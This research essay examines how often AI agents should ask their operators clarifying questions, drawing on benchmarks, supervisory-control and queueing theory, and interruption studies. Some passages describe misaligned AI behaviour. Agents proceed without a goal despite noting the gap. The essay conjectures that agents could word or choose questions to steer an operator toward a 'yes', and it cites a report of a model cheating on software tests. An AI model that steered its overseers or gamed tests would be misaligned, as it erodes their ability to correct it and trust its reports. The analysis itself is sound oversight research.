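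The zero for missing constraints measures the harm an unstated rule can do, not how obedient the agents were, because they failed by breaking a rule that nobody had told them. The estimates in the last column are optimistic, since they assume that one answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start.

How often agents asked depended more on the program they ran in than on the model. Agents in NullClaw, one of the four programs, asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with a gap, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. The standard deviation of the ask rate was 7.4 percentage points across programs and 3.9 across models. A model's low ask rate may therefore partly reflect the program it ran in.

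GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth of the five models when the instructions had gaps, with average success rates of 17.0 and 13.6 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8 per cent. The order was the same in the estimates that give models credit for asking questions, so unanswered questions don't explain the ranking.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, went further and replaced the entire task description with "xxxx" at 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated environments. The prompt still contained the earlier actions and the current situation, and the models were told to choose an action or ask a question. Five models each responded ten times to each moment. The table gives the share of responses in which the model acted.

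| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

If every one of these moments is counted as calling for a question, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 63.3 per cent for science experiments and 5.4 per cent for shopping. It was most likely to act when the situation suggested a next step. In the household chores, it acted in 99.7 per cent of responses when the next step was obvious, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and in 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or a place.

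Some models acted even though their written reasoning acknowledged that the requirements were missing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did this in 920 of the 960 cases in which it acted in the shop. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal. It then reasoned that the user must have wanted grey, since the history showed that the model had just selected grey, and it bought a grey curtain.

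That reasoning has some basis, since the recorded actions came from runs in which the agent knew the task and are therefore evidence of what the user wanted. Some of the other actions only gathered information. The experiment also scores single steps, so it doesn't show that agents would finish whole tasks this way. It does show that an agent can choose a plausible next step without knowing the purpose of the task, which may be why agents so rarely ask in the middle of one.

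Training may encourage this habit. A model can learn to imitate a recorded action without using the task description if the situation makes that action predictable. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs with complete descriptions, and found that the models' attention to the description generally fell while attention to the current situation rose. When they swapped in a different task, models that had trained for longer tended to repeat the original action more often, even though it was now wrong. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

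As a remedy, the researchers penalised the model during training if changing the task affected its predictions less than it had at the start. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. They did not test whether it also made the model ask more questions.

### Tests that answer the agent's questions

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured precision and recall directly. It used 300 tasks, half of them code repairs and half database queries. Trained annotators added three to five gaps to each task, for a total of 1,131 gaps, of which 42 per cent were missing facts, 36 per cent ambiguous requests and 22 per cent contradictions. One database query, for example, includes the phrase "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit.

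The agent has a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Another language model checks each question against the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question matches a gap. If not, it replies "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of questions that match a gap.

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without the tool and that at least one model usually passed when given all the answers. In the two pass rates below, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

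| Tasks | Model | Passed with all the answers | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
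| Code | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Code | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

The two GPT models mostly asked too few questions, but about half of the ones they asked were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance on database queries. On code, nearly three quarters of its questions were irrelevant, and it overlooked most of the gaps.

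Pass rates fell partly because the test's design requires an agent to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four independent gaps finds all four in only 14 per cent of attempts. Precision and recall are therefore better guides to the agents' judgement than pass rates.

Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task and ask questions but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Agents that ask the operator all their questions at the start would miss most such gaps.

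Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It received 0.3 for each question that matched a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps found. Counting only the rewards for single questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a match exceeds 25 per cent. Precision and recall improved on tasks held out from training, and training on database queries also improved questions about code. As with CLEAT, though, the same simulated human answered questions in both training and testing, which may have inflated the scores.

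*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to say that a model asks too many questions. The researchers used a language model to identify removable details in tasks from three existing benchmarks, deleted one or two details at a time, and ran agents on the resulting variants. Of the 285 variants they kept, agents failed every time on 121, had mixed outcomes on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing on 70.

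The agents could question a simulated user who had the original instructions. "Gain" is how much the share of variants solved in at least one of three attempts changed when the agent could question the user.

| Model | Tool use: asked | Gain | Office work: asked | Gain | Code repair: asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32.0 | 87% | 6.5 | 81% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21.0 | 32% | 4.2 | 0% | −1.0 |
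| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31.0 | 48% | 7.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26.0 | 18% | 4.8 | 12% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32.0 | 79% | 5.9 | 11% | 0.0 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 over-asks and the Gemini models under-ask. A language model that judged the questions found over-asking in 38 per cent of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any, the highest share for any model. The tool-use tasks support this conclusion, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Claude about 0.8. On code repair, however, GPT-5.2's questions raised its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent, while the models that seldom asked gained little or nothing. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on how much the operator minds spending a few minutes on questions compared with a failed repair.

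The Gemini models' low ask rates are stronger evidence that they ask too little than the judge's labels are. Among runs in which the agent asked questions, the judge found under-asking in 31 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's and 27 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's, but also in 25 per cent of each Claude model's. The labels also exclude runs in which the agent asked nothing, where under-asking is most complete.

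*ClarEval* tests eleven coding agents on 2,250 short programming problems, all of them unclear. GPT-5-Coder asked about 66 per cent of the missing technical details in its first reply and had recovered 95 per cent by the end of a longer conversation, so a test that stopped after one reply would have underrated it. Because all the problems are unclear, the results don't show how often an agent would ask when it didn't need to.

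### Deleted details and simulated users

These tests start from a complete task and remove, blur or contradict part of it, so the researchers know exactly what is missing. But the original writer thought those details worth including, while real operators are more likely to leave out what seems obvious to them or what they haven't thought about. ClarEval's developers had two experts rate how natural its problems looked next to real programming questions from Stack Overflow. The averages were 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the experts rated only 50 of the benchmark's problems, and they judged how the problems read, not which details they omitted.

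Deletion may also make gaps easier to spot than vague wording does. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", agents often made confident wrong assumptions. Their final benchmark uses only deletions. They also discard a variant if the deletion leaves a sensible new task. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can carry out without noticing any gap. Discarding such variants keeps the scoring fair, but it removes the gaps in scope that agents are most likely to overlook.

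The simulated users are more helpful than people in that they reply at once, never tire, and look up the answer in a complete specification. They can also be less helpful. HiL-Bench counts a sensible question as wasted if it is about something the annotators didn't list, even though a real colleague might have given a useful answer. No agent in these tests questioned the person who needed the work done, so the tests measure how well agents find known gaps better than how useful their questions would be in an office.

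The prompt can also affect the result. Giving a system a tool for asking a human suggests that there is something to ask about, and a sentence about the user's availability changes its behaviour further. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 100 tool-use variants, three times each, with different notes about the user. It asked 266 questions when the note described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The extra questions were useful, as they raised the average share of each task completed by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. An ask rate measured under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate under another.

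### Gaps that ordinary tests miss

Most coding benchmarks are meant to give complete instructions, and a program counts as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 4,487 runs that had passed such tests. For each run, a language-model agent listed what the prompt required and wrote new tests for requirements the official tests might have missed. It kept a new test only if the benchmark's own solution passed it. A second agent then rejected tests of anything the prompt didn't call for. In 34.4 per cent of the runs, the program broke at least one requirement.

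Most of these requirements were clear enough that asking would not have helped. But the audit also found gaps in the prompts. One task told the agent to write data to a named file, with a colon separating the format from the file's name, but didn't say what to do if the name itself contained a colon. The benchmark's solution handled that case, but many of the agents' programs did not. No official test checked it, so asking about colons would not have raised an agent's score.

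If a program violates a requirement that the prompt states, Yao and colleagues count it as an error. If the prompt only implies the requirement, they check whether more than half of the models with passing runs usually ignore it. If so, they classify the prompt as underspecified and don't count the violation against the program.

The rule is practical, but it assumes that what most models do is what a reader could reasonably infer. It would excuse a mistake when models share a misreading, as Richter and Papadakis found they can, or when they skip a requirement they understood because nothing tests it.

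The researchers also tried an audit that takes fewer resources because it reuses the tests written for one run on every other run of the same task. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks with hand-written tests, it rejected 1,822 passing runs, including about 920 that the full audit had not rejected. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts, a problem that a benchmark's scores don't reveal.

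Another approach is to score agents on whether they met the operator's need rather than whether they followed the literal instruction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 64 tasks to do this in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In one, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice.

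Each task has five requirements, and the user's first instruction covers at most two. The agent can discover the rest from the project's files, records and test runs. Asking the simulated user is of limited use, because the user doesn't know the other requirements either. The user learns of them only by seeing what goes wrong, such as a customer being charged twice, and then gives a new instruction.

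GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements on 64.1 per cent of the tasks when its instructions were complete. When they were partial, it met them all on 10.9 per cent at the first attempt and 29.7 per cent within four attempts. MiMo-v2.6-Pro did best with partial instructions, scoring 28.1 per cent at the first attempt and 62.5 per cent within four, compared with 81.3 per cent when they were complete. In 21 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent's own test run had printed the problem but the agent never fixed it. A test that counted only questions would miss these failures, because the agents needed to read the evidence they already had.

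Scoring by outcome rewards agents for going beyond their instructions. This is right when following the instructions exactly would mean charging customers twice, but an agent that is too confident about what its operator wants may also open files or change systems that the operator meant it to leave alone. *AM-Bench* guards against this better than a score for the finished work alone, because it scores obedience to constraints separately.

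Liu and colleagues also analysed 100 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary, whereas in several of the tests every instruction has such a gap. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52 per cent from the project. The rest had to come from the users, and the analysis doesn't show how many of those users could have answered a question at the start.

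## How many questions an operator can answer well

Tests with simulated users can't show how many questions a person could handle. Research on how people supervise robots offers a way to estimate this, by treating the operator's time as a resource that the robots share.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define *fan-out* as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. If a robot runs unattended for a time NT and each interaction then takes a time IT, the robot needs a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. The number of such robots that the operator has time for is

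fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If coding agents work for 30 minutes between questions and each answer takes the operator 5 minutes, one operator can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents, with six working while one gets its answer. Answering all seven takes 35 minutes, by which time the first agent has its next question ready.

Longer unattended runs don't always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for a long time, but only after someone has written its instructions in formal logic. An agent that ran for three hours after an hour of instruction would have a fan-out of only 180/60 + 1 = 4.

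In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested a version of the formula by having eight people race to search mazes with up to 18 simulated robots. In mazes with many obstacles, participants kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active, compared with 5.1 robots that planned their own routes. With fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. The controls were the same for all the robots, and the effort per interaction, which the researchers calculated from the other measurements, hardly differed, so the gain came from the robots' ability to continue for longer without help.

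However, each interaction seems to take more effort as the number of robots grows. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot so people could leave it alone for longer, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, but the effort per interaction rose by nearly 40 per cent. They suggest people spend more time working out which robot needs attention and recalling what it was doing. If an operator needs 3 extra minutes to recall each coding agent's task, an interaction takes 8 minutes and fan-out falls from 7 to 4.75.

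Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, used it to choose fleet sizes for a study. In trial runs, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the main kinds of interaction took 5 to 51 seconds.

### When questions have to wait

The seven-agent schedule works only if the questions arrive one at a time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robot arms would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't rule out many alerts arriving at once or a robot waiting a long time.

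Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows what happens when arrivals are irregular. In its simplest model, questions arrive at random and the time needed to answer them varies around an average S. If the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before the operator starts on a question is

wait = S · ρ / (1 − ρ)

If each answer takes 5 minutes, the average wait is 5 minutes when the operator is busy 50 per cent of the time, 12 minutes at 70 per cent, 45 minutes at 90 per cent and 95 minutes at 95 per cent.

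This model suits agents that move on to other work while they wait and so keep producing questions. A second model suits agents that stop until they get an answer, so the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents. The table applies the second model to agents that run for an average of 30 minutes between questions and whose questions take an average of 5 minutes to answer, with both times varying at random.

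| Agents | Operator busy | Average wait | Agents working at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 1.6 minutes | 2.5 |
| 5 | 64% | 4.1 minutes | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 7.9 minutes | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 17.3 minutes | 5.7 |
| 12 | 99% | 25.7 minutes | 5.9 |

Going from seven agents to twelve adds only one working agent on average and more than triples the wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, an operator could handle five of these agents, because a sixth would keep the operator busy 74 per cent of the time.

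Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time WT to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In an experiment to measure waiting time, 12 people supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Operators often failed to notice that an aircraft needed them, and this caused more delay than queues did. It accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

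Including the waits reduced the predicted maximum number of aircraft by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software that helped the operator. The smallest reduction came with software that carried out certain actions unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough.

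Developers who run several coding agents have the same trouble. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 of them, most of whom typically ran three sessions at once. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most reliably. If an operator takes 5 minutes on average to notice each question, the fan-out of the example agents falls from 7 to 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4.

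Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting and what they have asked, helps to plan the work, and records each session. They tested it with 16 developers, who had 20 minutes to complete six small coding tasks with it and 20 minutes for six others without it. The dashboard raised the average number of completed tasks from 4.2 to 5.7, and the average peak number of agents from 2.3 to 3.3. It did not significantly change how much control the developers felt they had. The developers didn't have to review the code, so the study doesn't show whether they also made better decisions.

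### Answers from a busy operator

Each question also breaks the concentration of an operator who has work of their own. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. Participants seemed to work faster to make up for the interruptions, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

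*Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?* found that interruptions did lower quality. In this experiment, 54 students each outlined and wrote three essays, with interruptions during the outlining of one, during the writing of another, and none during the third. Both interrupted essays were significantly worse than the third, and interruptions during the writing also made the essay shorter. Working faster may be enough to protect quality on a simple task but not on a complex piece of writing, though two studies are too few to establish this.

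Both experiments measured the work that was interrupted. The same harm could affect an operator who is checking one agent's work when another agent asks a question. Nurses also face interruptions during careful checks. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted. The researchers then introduced measures to protect the checks. Among interrupted nurses, the number who made errors in checking the volume of a drug in a syringe fell from 16 of 18 to 11 of 19, and the number who made errors in programming a pump fell from 17 of 18 to 11 of 19.

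Hospital staff who hear many alarms that need no action become slower to respond, or stop responding, a problem called *alarm fatigue*. An agent that asks too many questions could have the same effect on its operator. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent asks 10 questions a day, of which 8 matter, and the operator thinks carefully about 90 per cent of them. About 7 important questions then get a careful answer. If the agent asks 50 questions, of which 12 matter, and the operator thinks carefully about only 40 per cent, about 5 important questions get a careful answer, even though the agent asked more of them.

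Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve nearly all prompts about single actions but reject 39 per cent of plans, and that people notice less as prompts accumulate. The right reply to an approval prompt is usually "yes", so people can easily start approving by habit. A question about intent requires the operator to supply information that the agent lacks, which takes at least a little thought unless the agent offers a default. Attention may therefore fall more slowly for such questions, but that needs to be tested separately.

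### How a question can steer its answer

How useful an operator's answers are, even careful ones, depends on which questions the agent asks. Suppose a request for a report on a shop's best-selling products leaves ten points open, and the agent may ask about three and must settle the other seven itself. If the operator would object to the agent's own choice on four of the ten points, three questions picked at random would uncover 1.2 of those objections on average. An agent that could predict the operator's replies perfectly could choose questions that uncover three objections, or none.

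Better prediction therefore makes questions more useful, but also makes steering easier. Only a system that can predict how its operator will reply can choose the wording, the default and the order of the options to get a particular reply. The better it predicts, the less it learns from the reply. If it is 99 per cent sure that the operator will say "yes", the answer provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, and the exchange mainly produces a record that the operator agreed.

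This could happen without any intent to mislead. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and penalizes it whenever the operator corrects it, the agent will get more reward for asking questions that get a quick "yes" than for asking questions that expose a disagreement.

Experiments support only part of this argument. Survey researchers have shown that the choice and order of options can change people's answers, and participants in *Is That Clear?* saw less need to check a response after an assistant had consulted them. It is still conjecture that agents will learn to select questions for the answers those questions produce.

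A builder could test for steering by showing the same question to two groups of operators with the options in opposite orders. If 60 per cent choose revenue when it comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second, the order changes the answers of about 15 operators in 100. This test can't detect steering through which questions the agent asks, so the agent should also list the decisions it made without asking.

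### Budgets, batches and plans

An operator who does nothing but answer 5-minute questions can take about eight an hour before passing the 70 per cent limit. An operator who has other work and can spare 15 minutes an hour can take three. With five agents, that allows each agent one question every 100 minutes. A builder could enforce this *question budget* by giving each agent a quota, or by raising the penalty for asking until the agents stay within it.

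*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes something close to the second approach. Earlier systems mostly changed the order in which the operator handled requests, for example by putting the shortest first. In the 2018 system, each robot decides whether to join the queue, taking into account how serious a failure would be if it carried on alone. An agent that worked this way could ask a moderately useful question when the operator was free and make its best guess when the queue was long.

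A fixed quota can run out at the wrong time. An agent that has used its three questions on the layout of a report may have none left when it is about to delete files, so questions about irreversible actions should be exempt from the quota. A quota also conflicts with any guarantee that depends on asking. If a KWIK learner needs 20 abstentions to identify the right rule but is allowed only 10, it must either guess or stop working.

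Limits on interruptions also need enforcement. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* reports a hospital trial in which some staff wore a vest asking others not to disturb them while they gave out medicines. Interruptions affected 15.0 per cent of observed steps in the vest group and 20.8 per cent in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the gap had been wider before the trial, at 13.4 and 23.8 per cent. Most interruptions came from sources a vest can do little about, such as relatives, other patients, noise and telephones. Software can hold back an agent's questions more reliably.

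Batching questions means the operator has to recall the context only once. If recalling an agent's task takes 3 minutes and each answer takes another 2, five separate questions take 25 minutes and a batch of five takes 13. A batch of questions from five unrelated projects would save little, because the operator would have to recall each context separately. While it collects a batch, the agent must wait or work on a guess, and Gulati and colleagues found that an answer about the goal can lose most of its value early in a task. An urgent question from another agent may also have to wait 13 minutes while the operator finishes a batch.

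The operator can also review a plan instead of each step. Reviewing 40 steps at half a minute each takes 20 minutes and interrupts the operator 40 times, while reviewing a plan might take 10 minutes in one sitting. A plan also shows how the decisions fit together, which makes a wrong goal easier to spot.

A plan contains more to object to than a single decision, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. If each decision had an independent 3 per cent chance of drawing an objection, people would reject 39 per cent of plans that contained 16 decisions. A plan also can't cover gaps that become apparent only during the work, as many did on HiL-Bench. An agent with an approved plan therefore still needs to ask the operator when it finds a gap that could change the result, and the operator needs enough free time to notice the question.

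## Whether query rates stay manageable as systems become more capable

An operator who has 15 minutes an hour for questions that take 5 minutes each can answer three an hour. More capable agents won't change that limit, but they may affect how many questions arrive. A forecast of query rates depends on whether it counts questions per decision, per task or per hour of operator time, because one rate can rise while another falls.

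### Three query rates

For a single task,

queries per task = D · a · q

Here D is the number of decisions the agent makes, a is the chance that a decision is still ambiguous after the agent has used the available evidence, and q is the chance that the agent asks about an ambiguous decision. If an agent makes 100 decisions, 4 per cent of them are still ambiguous, and it asks a question for half of those, it asks 2 questions.

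The formula leaves out needless questions. If the agent also asks about 2 per cent of the 96 clear decisions, it adds 1.9 questions and nearly doubles the operator's load. As ambiguous decisions become rarer, needless questions take up a growing share of the operator's time unless the agent gets better at recognising clear cases.

Suppose that in a year the tasks people give agents become eight times as long, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and that the number of decisions grows in proportion.

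| | Today | In a year, same rate per decision | In a year, same number per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the task | 2 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Decisions | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Queries per decision | 2% | 2% | 0.25% |
| Queries per task | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Queries per hour's worth of work | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

If tasks grow from 2 hours' worth of work to 16, an agent that asked 2 questions per task has to ask one-eighth as often per decision to stay at 2. If its rate per decision doesn't change, the operator gets 16 questions per task, but still only one per hour's worth of work. An operator who delegates the same total amount of work in larger tasks would therefore get the same number of questions as before.

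The number of questions an operator gets per hour also depends on how much work the agents do in that hour. If an agent does 16 hours' worth of work in 2 hours and asks 16 questions, its operator gets 8 an hour. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. If each agent asked one question per hour of effort, the average researcher would get 3.1 questions an hour, already slightly more than an operator with 15 minutes to spare can answer. If the ratio rose eightfold, each agent could ask only about once every eight hours of effort for the operator to keep up.

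### How fast tasks are getting longer

Eightfold growth is plausible, though nobody has measured it precisely. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives METR's estimates as 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or about twelvefold a year. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and at 5 hours the growth would be between fivefold and sixfold a year.

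Measurements of newer models are even less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated, and METR considers none of these values reliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

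The time horizon is also relevant to only one part of the formula. METR's tasks are well-defined and self-contained, as Lee points out, whereas in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing. A long horizon therefore suggests that a model can make many decisions in a row, but doesn't show how many of those decisions would be ambiguous in ordinary work.

People may also delegate much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the real research tasks agents complete inside OpenAI lengthened far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections based on METR's chart implied. If delegated tasks only doubled in length in a year, halving the rate of questions per decision would keep the number of questions per task steady.

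### Reasons to expect fewer questions

A capable agent should be better at guessing what people want. The agent that was only 80 per cent sure that "best-selling" meant by revenue did better by asking, but one that knows the business well enough to be 97 per cent sure should guess, even though 3 operators in 100 will then get the wrong report without being asked.

An agent that remembers its operator's answers can ask even fewer questions, because one answer may settle many later decisions. Suppose an operator has 50 preferences that matter to a project, each equally likely to come up, and every task involves 16 ambiguous decisions that each depend on one of them. An agent that remembers every answer asks about 14 questions in the first task, 10 in the second, 4 in the fifth and fewer than 1 in the tenth. This works only if the agent knows which decisions each answer applies to. If it applies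 an old answer to a case the operator would treat differently, it makes a hard-to-notice mistake that a question would have prevented.

Agents can also fill some gaps from the files they work with or from general knowledge. In Pu and colleagues' tests of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92 per cent of the variants with missing background knowledge without asking, and letting it ask made no difference. It solved only 37 per cent of those with a missing constraint, and letting it ask raised that by 41 points. There were few variants with missing background knowledge, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that agents find some kinds of information much more easily than others.

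A good early question can also reduce D by preventing work in the wrong direction. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a separate model trained to ask clarifying questions on an agent's behalf. With this model, an agent built on Qwen3-32B needed 19.5 steps instead of 24, and its success rate rose from 18.7 to 21.2 per cent.

### Reasons to expect more

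An agent that can think of only one reading of an instruction has nothing to ask about. A more capable agent may see more ways to get the same instruction wrong. If asked for a shop's best-selling products, it may notice that "best-selling" could mean revenue or units, that returned goods might or might not count, and that the shop's two warehouses record sales on different dates.

More capable agents also take over different kinds of decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but 20 per cent of those about how to carry out the plan.

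Suppose a project has 20 planning decisions, 20 per cent of which are ambiguous to the agent, and 180 execution decisions, 1 per cent of which are. With Anthropic's division of labour, the agent makes 6 of the planning decisions and 144 of the execution decisions, and faces 2.6 ambiguous decisions on average. If it takes over the rest of the planning, it makes only 14 more decisions but faces an average of 5.4 ambiguous ones.

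Agents may also start to take actions for which the operator has no established practice. Earlier answers about editing a shop's website, for example, would be little help to an agent negotiating with the shop's suppliers.

Running more agents in parallel increases the number of questions an operator receives per hour, even if each agent asks no more often than before. Five agents that each need to know the same delivery policy will ask the operator about it five times unless they share the answer.

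Finally, a better agent may have more use for the answers. In the test with Qwen3-32B, the more capable of the four agents gained more from the clarifications. But Huang and colleagues measure the value of a question against what the same agent would achieve without asking, and a more capable agent does better both with and without the answer. With made-up numbers, an answer might raise success from 10 to 15 per cent for a weak agent, from 40 to 80 per cent for a stronger one, and from 95 to 97 per cent for one that already knows the operator well. The best number of questions could therefore rise with capability and then fall.

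### What the theorems imply for each rate

Under the learning theory, the query rate seems to fall, but mainly when measured per decision. The table shows how the number of queries in each result changes when a run becomes eight times as long. The first two rows give limits on queries, and the last two give the random queries that Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm makes.

| Result | Queries over the whole run | Queries per decision |
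|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning, which answers only when every interpretation agrees, with a finite list | Limit unchanged | Limit falls by a factor of 8 |
| Kosoy's agent, which delegates to an advisor | Rise by a factor of 1.7 | Fall by a factor of 4.8 |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent, one number per state | Rise by a factor of 4.8 | Fall by a factor of 1.7 |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent, ten numbers per state | Rise by a factor of 7.3 | Fall by a factor of 1.1 |

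An agent can therefore meet the theorists' goal of a query rate that approaches zero while it asks its operator more questions every year.

These results also cover a single run in which the right answers come from one unchanging source. In Plaut and colleagues' catastrophe model, for example, the mentor has a fixed policy. Later tasks need fewer questions when they share interpretations with earlier ones, because the agent can reuse the answers. But if each project brings new interpretations, or the operator's wishes change, the agent has to start learning again, and the theorems don't predict fewer questions per task.

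The theoretical bounds on queries don't limit how many an agent makes per hour, since an agent that works twice as fast reaches its queries twice as fast. They also don't include a term for capability. A more capable agent could need fewer queries if it starts with a shorter list of interpretations or describes each state more compactly, or more if it considers more possibilities. Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result shows that on some tasks, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

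### What developers have measured

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how often agents ask for clarification. In 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but by a smaller margin.

The most complex tasks presumably involve far more than twice as many decisions as the simplest, so Claude probably asked fewer questions per decision on them. Anthropic doesn't report the number of decisions, but its data on individual actions by agents built by other companies show a similar pattern. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving every step is less practical when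 there are many.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why it stopped.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

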